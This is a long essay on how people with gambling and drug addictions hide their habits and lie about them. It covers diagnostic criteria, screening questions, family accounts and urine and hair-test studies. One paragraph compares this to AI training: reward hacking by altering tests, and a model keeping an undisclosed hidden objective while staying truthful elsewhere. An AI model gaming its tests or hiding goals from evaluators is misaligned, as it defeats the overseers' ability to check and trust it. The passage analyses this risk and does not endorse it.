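# Concealment and lying in addiction, and what they suggest about narrow drives in AI

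## What addiction is and what its lies are meant to show

Addiction is drug use, or pursuit of another rewarding activity such as gambling, that continues despite serious harm and attempts to stop. People with addictions often hide what they take or spend, lie to their families about it and sometimes plan very carefully around the activity. Many seem to stay truthful about other things.

In an invented but ordinary case, an accountant keeps accurate books for her clients, files on time, and tells her husband when she has scraped the car. She has also bet on her phone for three years and lost about £30,000. She thinks about the next bet through much of the working day, and after a bad night she bets again to win the money back. She has tried to stop four times. She opened a second bank account with paperless statements, and when her husband asked why their savings were shrinking, she told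 him that a £200 boiler repair had cost £900. Nobody at her firm would call her dishonest, and she is honest about most things.

### The diagnosis, and where lying comes into it

"Addiction" is more an everyday word than a diagnosis. Clinicians in the United States and researchers in many other countries use the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, whose fifth edition (DSM-5) appeared in 2013. Its chapter on addictive disorders covers the substance use disorders and one disorder that involves no drug, gambling disorder. A severe substance use disorder is roughly what most people mean by drug addiction.

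For gambling disorder, a clinician looks for a recurrent pattern of gambling that causes significant impairment or distress, with at least four of nine signs present within twelve months. The list below paraphrases the criteria as they stand in SAMHSA's *DSM-IV to DSM-5 Gambling Disorder Comparison* (2016), a table from the US government's agency for substance abuse and mental health:

1. needing to bet more and more money to get the same excitement;
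2. restlessness or irritability when trying to cut down;
3. repeated failed efforts to control, reduce or stop the gambling;
4. frequent preoccupation with it, including planning the next venture and thinking of ways to get money for it;
5. gambling when distressed;
6. "chasing" losses, that is, returning another day to get even;
7. lying to conceal the extent of the gambling;
8. putting a relationship, job or educational opportunity at risk, or losing it;
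9. relying on other people for money when gambling has made finances desperate.

Four or five signs count as a mild disorder, six or seven as moderate, and eight or nine as severe. The accountant has at least four (failed attempts to stop, preoccupation, chasing, and lying), so a clinician who judged her impaired or distressed could diagnose a mild disorder. The previous edition required five of ten signs, including illegal acts to finance gambling, which the committee dropped.

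Substance use disorders have a different list of eleven criteria, which is the same for every class of drug, and a diagnosis requires at least two. Weinstock and Rash (2014), in *Clinical and Research Implications of Gambling Disorder in DSM-5*, count five symptoms that appear on both lists: preoccupation, loss of control, harm to the person's social and working life, tolerance (needing more for the same effect) and withdrawal. Lying is not among the eleven criteria for substance use disorders, so a man who hides vodka in the garage can receive the same diagnosis as a man who drinks the same amount at the kitchen table in front of his wife.

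This difference between the lists is weak evidence that gamblers lie more than drinkers do. Weinstock and Rash point out that a committee of experts votes on changes to the manual, and the result reflects compromise as well as evidence. The evidence behind the gambling list was also thin. In *Reliability, Validity, and Classification Accuracy of the DSM-5 Diagnostic Criteria*, Stinchfield, McCready and colleagues (2015) recall that the literature review for the previous edition found little on the criteria beyond clinicians' opinions and anecdotes. Perhaps lying stood out to those clinicians because gambling leaves no smell on the breath and no trace in urine, so families have to rely mostly on the gambler's own account. That is a guess, but it explains the difference at least as well as a real difference in honesty does.

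The lying criterion does seem to help identify pathological gambling. Stinchfield and colleagues cite a French study of 161 people seeking addiction treatment, in which lying was one of the four criteria that best separated pathological gamblers from other gamblers. Lying also appears early. Weinstock and Rash list lying, withdrawal, chasing losses and gambling to escape as the most commonly reported symptoms among people whose gambling causes trouble but falls short of the diagnosis, ahead of damaged relationships and financial bailouts. Both findings could be true if people who gamble without trouble rarely have anything to lie about, while those getting into trouble start lying well before the damage becomes serious.

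### Two questions that find most problem gamblers

Lying is informative enough about problem gambling that one of the two questions in a screening test is about it. Johnson (1997), in *The Lie Bet Questionnaire for Screening Pathological Gamblers*, reduced the ten criteria of the time to two questions using data from 362 men. Of these, 191 were pathological gamblers (the older name for people with gambling disorder) and 171 had no gambling problem. *Risk factors, physical and mental health burden*, a later study of Germans aged 40 to 80, gives the "bet" question as "Have you ever felt the need to bet more and more money?" The "lie" question is whether the person has ever "had to lie to people important to you" about how much they gambled. A yes to either question is a positive result.

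A screen's sensitivity is the share of people with the disorder whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the disorder whom it clears. In the original sample, sensitivity was 0.99 and specificity was 0.91. Johnson, Hamer and Nora (1998), in *The Lie/Bet Questionnaire for Screening Pathological Gamblers*, repeated the test on 146 pathological gamblers and 277 controls, this time including women, and found a sensitivity of 1.00 and a specificity of 0.85. The screen missed practically none of the gamblers and wrongly flagged about 42 of the controls.

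Of the people who screened positive in that second sample, 78% had the disorder. This figure depends heavily on how common the disorder is in the group tested, and about a third of this sample were pathological gamblers. In the general population the share is nearer 1%, by Weinstock and Rash's estimate. With the accuracy found in 1998, screening a thousand ordinary adults would flag all ten people with the disorder and roughly 150 without it, so only about one positive in sixteen would be correct. The screen probably does better than this in real populations, since many people hardly gamble and have no reason to answer yes. Götestam, Johansson and colleagues (2004), in *Validation of the Lie/Bet Screen for Pathological Gambling*, tested the questions on 2,014 adults and 3,237 adolescents in Norway and found high sensitivity and specificity, but a positive result was still a comparatively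 weak predictor.

Some of the accuracy is also built in, because both questions restate diagnostic criteria. Anyone who says yes to one already meets part of the diagnosis that the screen is supposed to predict. Stinchfield and colleagues object to the same kind of overlap in an earlier evaluation of the DSM-5 criteria. They avoided most of it in their own evaluation, which included 3,247 people, by comparing people in gambling treatment with people from the community. The full list of nine criteria performed well there, but that result doesn't show how well lying performs alone.

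Later reviewers have been lukewarm about the Lie/Bet. Dowling, Merkouris and colleagues (2019), in *The diagnostic accuracy of brief screening instruments for problem gambling*, found five of twenty short instruments accurate enough for both problem gambling and at-risk gambling. The Lie/Bet was not one of them, and they rated it only "promising". In England, *Tools for identification and assessment of harmful gambling* (2023), a draft review for NICE, the national body that issues clinical guidance, found no applicable study of any brief screen in general settings such as a family doctor's surgery. The review committee had excluded American studies because prevalence and health systems differ. NICE's final guideline, *Gambling-related harms* (2025), advises professionals to ask directly ("Do you gamble?") and warns that stigma, shame and fear of disclosure can keep people from talking. Researchers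 still use the two Lie/Bet questions. Saldaña-Ruiz, Gómez-Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Mediterranean Diet Adherence and Screening Indicators of Gambling-Related Problems*, put them to 496 young adults in Salamanca as a screen, not a diagnosis.

The "lie" question works only if people who have lied to their families tell the truth to a stranger with a questionnaire, and evidently many do. This is weak evidence that they lie to particular people, mainly because the people in the original studies were already identified as gamblers and had less left to protect. The question can't show how far the lying spreads beyond gambling, because someone who lies only about gambling and someone who lies about everything would both answer yes.

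### Wanting, doing and hiding

Several words that everyday speech runs together need separating, and the accountant can supply the examples.

A drive is a standing source of motivation toward one kind of outcome, whatever its mechanism. A woman addicted to gambling has a drive to gamble even while her whole attention is on a tax return. A craving is a strong, felt desire that comes and goes, often after a cue. She might see a betting advert during a football match, badly want to bet, and half an hour later no longer feel the desire. Because the definition of a drive doesn't specify a mechanism, the word can apply to something that may feel nothing, but applying "craving" to it would need a further argument.

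A habit is a response that a cue triggers regardless of the current value of its result. A woman who gambles might open the betting app out of habit whenever she sits down on the train, even on a day when she knows the site is closed for maintenance. An action is goal-directed when a person chooses it because they expect and want a certain result, which is their goal, and changes it when the expectation or the desire changes. For example, when the woman's husband begins working from home, she moves her betting to the office at lunchtime. An instrumental goal is one she pursues because it helps her reach another goal, as when she makes sure to collect the post before he does, though she has no interest in the post itself.

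A compulsion is motivation that a person cannot resist, or can resist only with great difficulty, often against her own judgement. Theorists disagree about whether such motivation is ever literally impossible to resist. For example, a gambler decides at dinner to stop for good, then places another bet at one in the morning while still believing she should stop. Compulsion, craving, habit and goal-directed action overlap in practice. A single evening's gambling can begin with a craving, continue partly out of habit, and include careful, goal-directed steps to hide the screen.

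Concealment is keeping a fact from someone by any means, including silence and the removal of traces, as when she deletes the gambling app before dinner. Lying is stating something one believes is false so that someone else will believe it, as she did about the £900 boiler. Denial is failing or refusing to believe an unwelcome fact about oneself despite good evidence. She is in denial when she sees three years of losses on the screen and thinks she has had a run of bad luck. If she then tells her husband that she has no problem, and believes it, she is wrong but not lying. The diagnostic criterion concerns lies, so a gambler whose husband never asks may conceal everything for years without meeting it.

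### The claim in three parts

People tend to draw a three-part claim from cases like this about how motives and abilities fit together. First, the drive is narrow, because her pull to gamble doesn't extend to other things. Second, the planning that serves it is general, because she hides her bets with the same foresight and knowledge of banking that she sells to her clients. Third, she stays honest in other areas of her life. Each part can be false while the other two are true, so evidence for one does little to support the others.

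Suppose she really wants to escape low moods, and betting is just her current way of doing it. If she lost her phone, she would drink instead. Her planning would be as general as before, and she would be as honest about everything else, but her drive would not be narrow. The evidence is compatible with this. Gambling when distressed is a diagnostic criterion for gambling disorder, and Weinstock and Rash report that over half of people with the disorder have had a substance use disorder at some point. That doesn't settle the matter, since one person can have two narrow drives, or a trait such as impulsivity that makes several addictions more likely.

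Or suppose that her concealment consists of a few routines that once worked, such as drawing cash from the same machine and telling the same story about a late meeting. When the bank starts sending alerts to her husband, she carries on as before, and he finds out within a week. Here the drive is narrow and she is honest elsewhere, but she does hardly any planning. Clinicians evidently see planning often enough to have included it in the preoccupation criterion. It is still unclear how flexible that planning is, and we can find out by looking at what people do when their circumstances change.

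Honesty elsewhere could fail too. She needs a fake invoice to support the story about the boiler and an invented friend in trouble to explain the missing evenings, and after another year she is lying to her sister and her employer about things that have no connection with betting. It seems more sensible to sort these lies by purpose than by subject. A lie about a boiler that protects the gambling then belongs with the gambling, and "honesty elsewhere" means honesty when a lie would not protect it. This makes the claim easier to satisfy but less comforting to her husband, because after three years protecting the gambling can involve lying about a good deal of their life together.

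The comparison with AI comes from the way developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots. They first adjust a model's numerical parameters, often billions of them, until it predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous collection of writing. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model makes many attempts at a task, a scorer (a human rater, another model or an automatic test) scores each one, and an algorithm shifts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. As with reinforcement in animals, behaviour becomes more likely because reward followed it. Scorers are imperfect, so a model can learn reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the intended task, for instance by altering a software test instead of fixing the software. The worry is that enough reward of this kind could give a model something like a narrow drive,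 alongside its general skill at planning and at writing things people believe. Such a model might then keep a hidden objective, a goal it pursues but does not disclose when asked. Researchers have also observed a contrasting pattern, emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in many other areas. A model like that should be easier to catch. A model that resembled the accountant could answer a thousand ordinary questions truthfully, and an evaluator would learn very little from those answers about the one subject on which it lied.

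## How people hide an addiction

Someone who hides an addiction has to solve the same few problems every month. Suppose a man brings home £3,000 a month and loses £600 of it betting on football. Rent, bills, food and the car take £2,300. The partner he lives with believes that he saves £400 of what is left and spends the other £300.

He has to cover the £600 he spent on betting before she notices it is missing. He takes sandwiches to work and gives up the gym, which saves £150. He pays £250 less into savings and puts £200 of groceries on a credit card she doesn't know about. This is ordinary budgeting, and it works for one month, but only the £150 is a real saving. The other £450 is either missing from their savings or owed on the card. If he does this every month, that adds up to £5,400 in a year, before interest.

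The betting also takes about 25 hours a month, so he needs to schedule it. He does most of it on his phone late in the evening. When he occasionally spends a Saturday in a betting shop, he plays a real five-a-side game in the morning and says that it ran late. Phones have made the time spent gambling much easier to hide. *Level of Agreement Between Problem Gamblers' and Collaterals' Reports* (Magnusson, Nilsson and colleagues, 2019) cites a survey in which 29% of problem gamblers preferred to gamble online because it was easier to hide, compared with 5% of social gamblers.

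He also removes records, such as bank statements and the bookmaker's emails. To do this well, he has to know which traces exist and predict which ones his partner will look at. He also has to predict what she might check when she asks why he is short of money a week before payday. A good cover story explains what she has already seen and gives her nothing new to check. If he said his overtime had been cut, she would probably believe him, but she might mention it to a colleague's wife, who knows there is plenty of overtime.

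To keep the story consistent, he mostly has to remember what he told each person. He might tell his partner about the overtime, his mother about a car repair, his brother about a bad month and a friend about a late tax refund. Four people with four stories make six pairs who could compare what they heard, and eight people would make 28. He could tell everyone the same story, but it would have to fit what each of them already knows, so he decides what to say person by person. He admits to his brother, who also bets and would spot a lie, that he lost £100 at the weekend, and he says nothing at work.

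People use these skills to keep ordinary secrets too. If the gambler were planning a £600 surprise birthday weekend for his partner, he would find the money somewhere she wouldn't look, invent a reason for the afternoon he spent visiting hotels, delete the confirmation emails and work out which friends could keep a secret. That secrecy would end when the weekend arrived, but hiding his gambling requires the same skills for years, with no set date when he can stop.

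### What relatives notice

Most of the evidence on how often people successfully hide an addiction comes from relatives who eventually found out. In earlier interviews that Magnusson and colleagues summarise, some relatives knew nothing about the gambling until a financial crisis. Others had talked about it almost constantly and still didn't know its scale. Hiding how much one gambles is probably easier than hiding that one gambles at all, because the gambler can admit to some gambling whenever a relative gets suspicious.

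For *Gambling problems in the family*, Wenzel, Øren and Bakken (2008) posted questionnaires to a random sample of Norwegians aged 16 to 74, and 3,483 people replied, 36.1% of those the letters reached. The researchers adapted the two Lie/Bet questions to ask about a close relative's gambling. They found that 3.4% of respondents had noticed a relative spending more and more on gambling, and 2.9% had experienced a relative lying about how much he or she gambled. They classed the 70 people (2.0%) who said yes to both as affected relatives. About two-thirds of this group reported family conflicts over the gambling, and almost half said it had made the family's finances worse.

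People can report only the lies they have discovered, so a survey like this misses the best-hidden gambling. Wenzel and colleagues assume that relatives with a grievance were keener to reply, which would bias the results in the other direction. Nobody had checked the reworded questions against what the gamblers said. Of the 118 people who had noticed rising spending, 48 reported no lie. Perhaps their relatives gambled openly, or were never asked about it, or lied without being caught.

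Wenzel and colleagues infer that relatives are highly aware of gambling problems, partly because the 2.0% of respondents who reported a relative's problem slightly exceeds the 1.6% whose own answers marked them as problem gamblers. This seems too optimistic. If every problem gambler had three close relatives who all knew, the share reporting a relative's problem should be closer to 5%. This estimate is rough because the two-question definition is strict and gamblers' families overlap, but the gap is consistent with many relatives not knowing.

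Interviews give more detail about how people hide an addiction, but from far fewer people. *Understanding gambling in the United Kingdom* (Azemi, Avdyli and Bytyqi, 2023) reports interviews with nine women in London: four ex-wives, four daughters and a sister of gamblers. The women said the gamblers denied everything when confronted. One man said he was using the money to help his cousin and other relatives. Three of the daughters said the gambler responded to evidence with verbal abuse and threats. Abuse can also keep a fact hidden, because it makes asking unpleasant, and it requires no planning.

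Takiguchi, Kawanishi and Samuelsson (2022), in *Secrecy, self-blame and risks for social exclusion*, spoke to six relatives of gamblers in Japan. One mother realised something was wrong when her son failed to pay his rent and college tuition, but he had hidden from her that the reason was gambling. Another mother repaid about 10 million yen (roughly $75,000) of her son's debts over five or six years. When her siblings asked whether he was all right, she told them he was fine.

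British families describe the same kind of silence. Ray, Grimani and colleagues (2026), in *Affected others’ perspectives on the burden, drivers, and prevention of gambling-related harms*, ran focus groups in north-east England with ten adults harmed by someone else's gambling and ten teenagers who lived with an adult who gambled. One adult said the hardship was "not just the money, it's the lies, the worry, the not knowing." Adults also recalled treating the gambling as a phase until it "really blows up", and teenagers hid a parent's gambling from their friends out of embarrassment. So gamblers often have help hiding their gambling, sometimes from people who would like them to stop.

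All of these interview samples are small, but how they were recruited matters more. Azemi and colleagues found participants through other participants, and they report twelve volunteers but count nine women and two men, which makes eleven. Takiguchi and colleagues recruited from seminars that the first author ran for families. Ray and colleagues didn't assess how severely the teenagers' parents gambled. People who volunteer for such research mostly come from families where the hiding has failed and done a lot of damage, so the samples probably exaggerate how much gamblers lie and understate how well they do it. The studies also lack the gamblers' own accounts.

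### How much do relatives know?

Magnusson and colleagues studied 133 pairs, each made up of a problem gambler and a partner, parent or other close person, who had signed up for a Swedish trial of internet-based treatment. Before treatment began, both members of each pair filled in a calendar of the gambler's losses for the previous 30 days. The researchers measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when both members of every pair give the same figure and close to 0 when they agree no better than strangers would. The result was 0.57 (plausible range 0.48 to 0.64), which they call fair agreement.

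The choice of statistics made a large difference. The usual calculation gave 0.76 on the same data, but it assumes that losses follow a bell curve, and a few people lose enormous sums. Magnusson and colleagues used a model that allows for extreme losses and for people who report none, and it fit the data much better.

Relatives' estimates of the gamblers' losses were, on average, hardly lower than the gamblers' own, which suggests that the gamblers weren't hiding most of their losses from their families. Both groups put the losses at around 1,400 kronor a day, or nearly $160, and in 43% of pairs the relative gave the higher figure. But 14% of relatives reported no losses at all, compared with 6% of gamblers. Some relatives evidently knew there was a problem but didn't know it had continued that month.

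Agreement would presumably be lower in households where the gambler had admitted nothing. These pairs had enrolled together, so the gambler had already admitted to a problem and the relative could have asked for the figures. Many of the gamblers also bet online, where records are easy to look up. Disagreement doesn't prove lying, since gamblers may misremember. Magnusson and colleagues cite a study of 2,259 online gamblers in which only 10% could accurately recall both their wins and their losses.

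Agreement also depended on which relative was reporting. Partners agreed with gamblers about the size of losses better than parents did (0.65 against 0.46), though the difference became inconclusive once the analysis included reports of no losses. Parents agreed better about debts (0.75 against 0.36), which is odd because partners see the gambler nearly every day. This may be because gamblers turn to their parents for help with debts, as the Japanese families' stories suggest, and have to say how much they owe. The parents' children were also younger, at 27 on average, and may have had simpler finances. Magnusson and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

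### Busy lives and good work

Research on heroin users covers planning much more, but mostly the planning that goes into getting the drug. *Taking Care of Business* (1969), by Edward Preble and J. J. Casey, describes poor heroin users in four New York neighbourhoods. Preble and Casey interviewed hospital patients and people on the street, and spent time among them. Heroin was expensive and of poor quality, so using it every day was more or less a full-time job. They argued that it gave these men and women little euphoric escape, but did give them a purpose and a busy, if deviant, working life.

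Dembo (1997) reviewed the article nearly three decades later in *Review of E. Preble and J. J. Casey, "Taking care of business"*. Walters's *"Taking Care of Business" Updated* described a later group of men who used heroin every day. They also spent most of their time getting money and connections, and in some respects led quite ordinary lives.

Preble also helped with a study that measured this, *The Economic Behavior of Street Opiate Users* (Johnson, Goldstein and colleagues, 1983). The researchers recruited 201 people in Harlem and asked them what they had earned, stolen, bought and used each day, for a total of 11,417 days. The daily heroin users each committed almost 1,000 major offences a year, most of them small jobs in drug selling, and made a little over $11,000 in cash from crime. That is about $11 an offence, plus some payment in drugs. They were busy, but "resourceful" may be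 too generous a word for work that paid so badly. Although they had reason to avoid the police, they were highly visible on the street, so the study provides a lot of evidence about planning but rather little about concealment.

People vary a great deal in how well they hide an addiction. A woman in *The rise of injecting drug use in east Africa*, a case study from Kenya, avoided leaving marks on her arms for a time, but got sores and wounds elsewhere. *Controlling Chaos*, on long-term crack users in Vancouver, includes a woman who pays her bills, keeps her appointments and smokes in the evening in front of the television. Sam, a methamphetamine user in *Survival Tactics and Strategies of Methamphetamine-Using HIV-Positive Men*, is much worse at hiding his use. He tries to walk in a way that won't make the police suspect he is high, but he fidgets so much that they regularly stop and arrest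 him. He has a drive to use the drug, but he struggles with other tasks too, such as getting a free bus pass. Methamphetamine may well be part of the reason, but his case fits the idea that people hide an addiction with whatever general competence they have, and that the drive doesn't add to it.

Clinicians who divert drugs, taking for themselves what was intended for patients, should be near the top of this range. They have to get past stock records and colleagues who know what intoxication looks like. Doing their job well helps them avoid suspicion. The surgeon William Halsted is a famous example of someone whose competence helped hide an addiction, though he was hiding morphine use, not diversion. The Schaffer Library of Drug Policy, an online archive, reproduces part of a private history by the physician William Osler, Halsted's colleague at Johns Hopkins Hospital. The senior doctors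 knew of Halsted's addiction and at first gave him only a minor post, but he did so brilliantly that they made him chief of surgery. Osler believed that Halsted had stopped, because it didn't seem possible to take morphine and do so much. About six months later he saw Halsted in a severe chill, apparently from withdrawal, and realised he had been wrong.

Osler made the understandable mistake of treating good work as evidence of abstinence, so Halsted could mislead him on this point without lying. But people remember Halsted because he was a great surgeon. Doctors who took morphine and operated badly presumably lost their posts and were forgotten, so his case shows that someone can do excellent work while addicted, but not how often this happens.

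### Why they hide it

The man who bets £600 a month could have several reasons for hiding it. He may want to protect his access to betting, because his partner would take over the bank account if she knew. He may fear punishment, since she might leave him or his employer might stop trusting him with cash. He may be ashamed. Or he may want to spare her because she is already worried about her ill mother. Most people who hide an addiction probably have more than one of these motives, and the same lie about overtime would serve them all.

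A change in the gambler's circumstances can remove one motive for hiding his betting and leave others. If his partner had no power over his money, he would no longer need to hide the betting from her to be able to continue, but he could be just as ashamed. If he stopped for good, he would have no access to betting left to protect, so continued silence about the old losses would point to shame, fear of punishment or a wish to spare her. Takiguchi and colleagues report that gamblers who have abstained for as long as a decade can still feel ashamed of the harm they did to their families.

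The Harlem research is a natural test of what happens when the risks of telling fall. Johnson and colleagues found that people who lived by theft and drug dealing would answer virtually any question, given a promise of confidentiality and a modest payment. The interviewers weren't going to arrest them or take away their heroin, and they weren't family. *A qualitative exploration of daily path and daily routine*, a study of people in Ukraine who inject drugs, describes a similar case. Tetiana, who is 42, has little to hide from the boyfriend she lives with, because he knows about her drug use and gives her money. She buys drugs with other people, though, and is still careful about which of them she brings home. Neither case isolates one motive, since a confidential interview lowers the risks of punishment, losing access and shame all at once. But both suggest that people hide drug use where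 they expect telling to harm them, and much less elsewhere.

Relatives also hide gambling problems, which helps separate concealment from the drive to gamble. The Japanese mother who told her siblings that her son was fine had no urge to gamble. Like him, she had to keep her stories consistent and stop people from finding out, but she did it because she feared questions and wanted to keep up appearances. The teenagers in north-east England hid a parent's gambling because it embarrassed them. Shame is therefore enough to cause concealment without any addictive drive, so we can't assume that the drive makes a gambler hide his losses.

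A person whose only motive was a drive to bet would have no reason to hide it unless he also believed that someone who found out would interfere. If he believed that and had some ability to plan, hiding his betting would become an instrumental goal, because it would protect his access to betting. He would fear punishment only if it threatened that access. He would want to stay out of a prison where he couldn't bet, but he wouldn't mind his partner leaving unless she took the money with her. He wouldn't feel shame, which requires caring about his own standards or other people's opinion of him, and he would have no wish to spare anyone.

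Such a man would also tell the truth whenever it helped him bet. He would confess everything to his mother if he thought she was more likely to pay his debts than to take away his phone. Real gamblers turn to their families for money often enough that this is one of the diagnostic criteria, but many hide their debts for as long as they can, even from people who would have paid.

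## Whether the dishonesty stays confined to the addiction

A man who lies to his partner about overtime to hide his addiction might still be truthful with his dentist, his football team and the tax office. To find out, researchers would need to measure the same people's honesty about their drug use or gambling and about something unrelated, and compare the results with those of similar people without an addiction.

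Researchers can check honesty about drug use fairly easily by asking people what they have taken in the past few days and then testing their urine. To measure honesty about other matters, psychologists use cheating tasks. The review *The Role of Cognition in Dishonest Behavior* lists the common ones, including private die rolls and games in which one player sends another a message that may be false. In the die task used for *Beyond attention*, healthy adults rolled a die under a cup 25 times, alone in a room. Before each roll, a computer showed them which three numbers would win £1, and afterwards they typed in what they had rolled.

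An honest person wins 12.5 of 25 rolls on average. Someone who reports 18 wins may just have been lucky, since about 2 in 100 honest people would do at least that well. But if 50 people report 700 wins in 1,250 rolls, when honest reports would come to about 625, luck is very unlikely to explain the difference. Researchers can therefore use this task to estimate how much a group lied, but they usually can't tell which members did.

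The task can therefore test whether the lying is confined to the addiction. Suppose a clinic gave it to 200 people whose urine had tested positive for heroin, half of whom had admitted using it and half of whom had denied it. If people who lie about heroin also tend to lie about other things, those who denied using it should report more wins than those who admitted it. If the lying is confined to the drug, both groups should report about as many wins as people with no addiction do.

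Cash prizes make this hard to test because a gambler can bet the £1 he wins by lying about a die roll, so the lie may serve the gambling. A better prize would be useless for betting, such as praise for a high score. Someone who owes £30,000 also has more reason than most people to want an extra £5. Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017), in *Incentives and cheating*, studied how incentives affect cheating in ordinary participants, and researchers would need to account for incentives before attributing extra cheating to addiction. They would also need to know which drugs participants had taken that day. *Beyond attention* reports that methylphenidate, a stimulant prescribed for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, reduced dishonesty in healthy adults. A drug may therefore change how honest someone is for a few hours, whether or not they are addicted to it.

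Studies of this kind seem to be very rare, and possibly nobody has published one. The nearest laboratory work measures something else. For *Development of a Chinese werewolf deception database*, researchers filmed 26 people with drug addictions and 58 healthy students playing Werewolf, a party game in which some players have to lie about who they are. The researchers wanted to study facial movements, and because the rules required lying, the films can't show who was more willing to lie. Gautier, Mange and colleagues studied how patients with severe alcohol use disorder judge moral dilemmas. Gautier, Brevers and colleagues, in *Unfairness sensitivity and equity in severe alcohol use disorder*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. People who care about fair shares may still lie, so their choices in this game don't show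 how honest they are.

### Checking people's word against urine and hair

Without a direct test, the next best evidence is whether people lie about drug use everywhere or only where the truth would have bad consequences for them. Someone who had stopped caring about the truth would mislead a nurse who can't punish him about as often as a probation officer who can send him back to prison. Someone who lies to protect himself, or his drug use, would tell the nurse the truth.

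Kab, Evans and colleagues (2012), in *Testing for amphetamine-type stimulant (ATS) use to ascertain validity*, asked 200 young sex workers in Phnom Penh about their use of amphetamine-type drugs and tested their urine at the same visit. Of the 28 women who tested positive, 25 (89.3%) had reported using in the previous two days. The women knew that honest answers would bring no punishment, and a local women's organisation that they trusted had recruited them. But they also knew that the researchers would test their urine, so lying would not have hidden their drug use. With only 28 positive tests, the true figure could plausibly be as low as 78%.

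In Khamene, a city in north-west Iran, people were much less forthcoming. *The validity of self-reported drug use with urine test* (Ashrafi, Aminisani and colleagues, 2018) studied 1,038 adults aged 35 and over, and only 27 reported using drugs. The researchers tested urine from 25 of those 27 and from a random 259 of the people who had said no. The tests were positive for 22 of the 25 and 32 of the 259. If that second rate held for all 1,011 people who said no, about 125 users had denied using drugs, and only 15% of users had told the truth. No woman reported any drug use, but 7 of the 68 women in the random sample tested positive.

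An earlier study in northern Iran had found a figure of 93% for opium. Ashrafi and colleagues attribute the gap partly to custom, since Turkmen people in the north use opium as a traditional medicine without stigma, while Azari people in the north-west disapprove of drug use. This is probably the most striking evidence that honesty about drugs depends on the consequences of admitting use, but the comparison is imperfect. The researchers themselves describe their evidence for Azari attitudes as anecdotal. They also tested for methamphetamine, which accounted for 22 of the 54 positive results and may be harder to admit to than opium anywhere.

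*Validity of self-reported substance use* (Khalili, Esmaeili Nadimi and colleagues, 2021) compared young people in two settings in Rafsanjan, Iran. One group had joined a research cohort. The other had declined to join and later came to primary health care centres for a check-up. Among people who tested positive for opium, 39.4% of the research group and 50% of the health-centre group reported using it in the past 72 hours. For methadone the figure was about 20% in both settings, and for cannabis it was 10% and 12.5%. Setting made no statistically significant difference.

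This result is only weak evidence against strategic lying, because people probably risked about as much by telling the truth in both places. In each, a trained interviewer asked the questions face to face and typed the answers into a computer. In the research group, 67 people said they had used opium in the past year and only 13 said they had used it in the past three days, but 33 tested positive. Answers also matched the tests better when the question covered the whole year. Apparently some people were willing to say that they used opium but not that they had used it this week. Others may have misjudged whether the last time was three days ago or four.

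Earlier research that Kab and colleagues summarise fits the same pattern. Self-reports of drug use have varied in accuracy among people under arrest, and have been more accurate in emergency departments and sexual health clinics. People who report using drugs often are also more likely than occasional users to admit recent use. If addiction made people less truthful in general, we would expect the opposite. However, researchers usually learn how often people use drugs by asking them, so the frequent users in these studies are partly people who had already decided to be honest.

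### Mismatches that may not be lies

A positive drug test after a denial proves a lie only if the test is accurate and the person knew what they had taken. Böss, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic and clinical profiles of drug-induced psychosis*, examined the records of 340 patients at two Munich hospitals and found that 1.4% of everyone tested had failed to report opiates and 28.6% had failed to report sedatives. Among patients who tested positive for the drug in question, the rates were 9% for opiates (4 of 44) and 68% for sedatives (80 of 118).

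Hospital staff may have given many of the patients sedatives to calm them down before taking the sample. That is a likelier explanation for the sedative figure than lying, since it would be odd for patients to admit to heroin but lie about tranquillisers. Böss and colleagues couldn't separate these sedatives from those that patients took themselves. They also included only people whose recent drug use both the patient and a test had confirmed, which leaves out anyone who had hidden everything. The study therefore probably overstates patients' honesty about opiates and understates their honesty about sedatives.

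Some people leave out drug use even when they answer privately. Binkowska, Pałczyński and colleagues (2026), in *Substance use assessment*, gave 75 adults in Poland a questionnaire to complete alone and seal in an envelope, and compared the answers with drugs in their hair, which preserves traces for about three months. Sixteen people (21.3%) had left out at least one drug. The proportions were higher among those who tested positive for a particular drug. Of the 18 people positive for MDMA (ecstasy), 7 had left it out, and of the 10 positive for cocaine, 4 had.

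Several of those sixteen may have been honest. Dealers often mix other drugs into ecstasy, so a person can test positive for something they never knowingly took, and people forget what they took at a party two months ago. Others had a reason to lie that was unrelated to addiction. Volunteers had to say they used no drugs to join the comparison group, and anyone who lied to get in would have needed to repeat the lie on the questionnaire. The hair test also missed some drug use. Forty people reported using cannabis, but only 32 tested positive for it.

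The wording of questions can also produce wrong answers. Johnson (2014), in *Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys*, notes that questionnaires don't always use the names that drug users use, so a person may answer no when asked about a drug they know by another name. He also reviews mixed evidence that heavy drinkers are harder to reach and less willing to take part. If the most secretive people refuse to be interviewed, these studies overstate how honest people with addictions are.

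A larger problem is that most of these studies didn't pick out people with addictions. Binkowska and colleagues screened out cannabis users who showed signs of a disorder, and the Iranian studies sampled the general population. Some of the people who denied use in Khamene may have smoked opium twice a year and been embarrassed about it. Hiding drug use to avoid stigma is still strategic in a broad sense, but the lie needn't protect their access to the drug.

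Together, the tests make it unlikely that drug users lie indiscriminately, but they are much weaker evidence on whether the lying is confined to drugs. A con artist is honest when he has nothing to lose by it, and he would probably have told the researchers in Phnom Penh the truth. People who lie more when the truth carries a greater penalty may therefore be lying only to protect their drug use, or they may lie about anything when they stand to gain. To distinguish the two, we need to look at what people do when a lie would gain them something unrelated to drugs.

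### Stealing to pay for it

Dishonesty spreads beyond the addiction most clearly in matters of money, because gambling and illegal drugs are expensive. Turner, Stinchfield and colleagues (2015), in *Endorsement of Criminal Behavior Amongst Offenders*, explain why the diagnostic manual's committee dropped the criterion on illegal acts, which covered forgery, fraud, theft and embezzlement to finance gambling. Several studies had found that it added little to the accuracy of the diagnosis, because people rarely reported such acts unless they had several other signs. The manual's text on lying now says that a gambler's deceit may include covering up these crimes, so hiding a theft counts towards the diagnosis even though the theft itself doesn't.

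The removal therefore isn't evidence that gamblers seldom steal. If people steal mainly after several other signs have appeared, that is roughly what we would expect if stealing were a late consequence of gambling, after savings and credit have run out.

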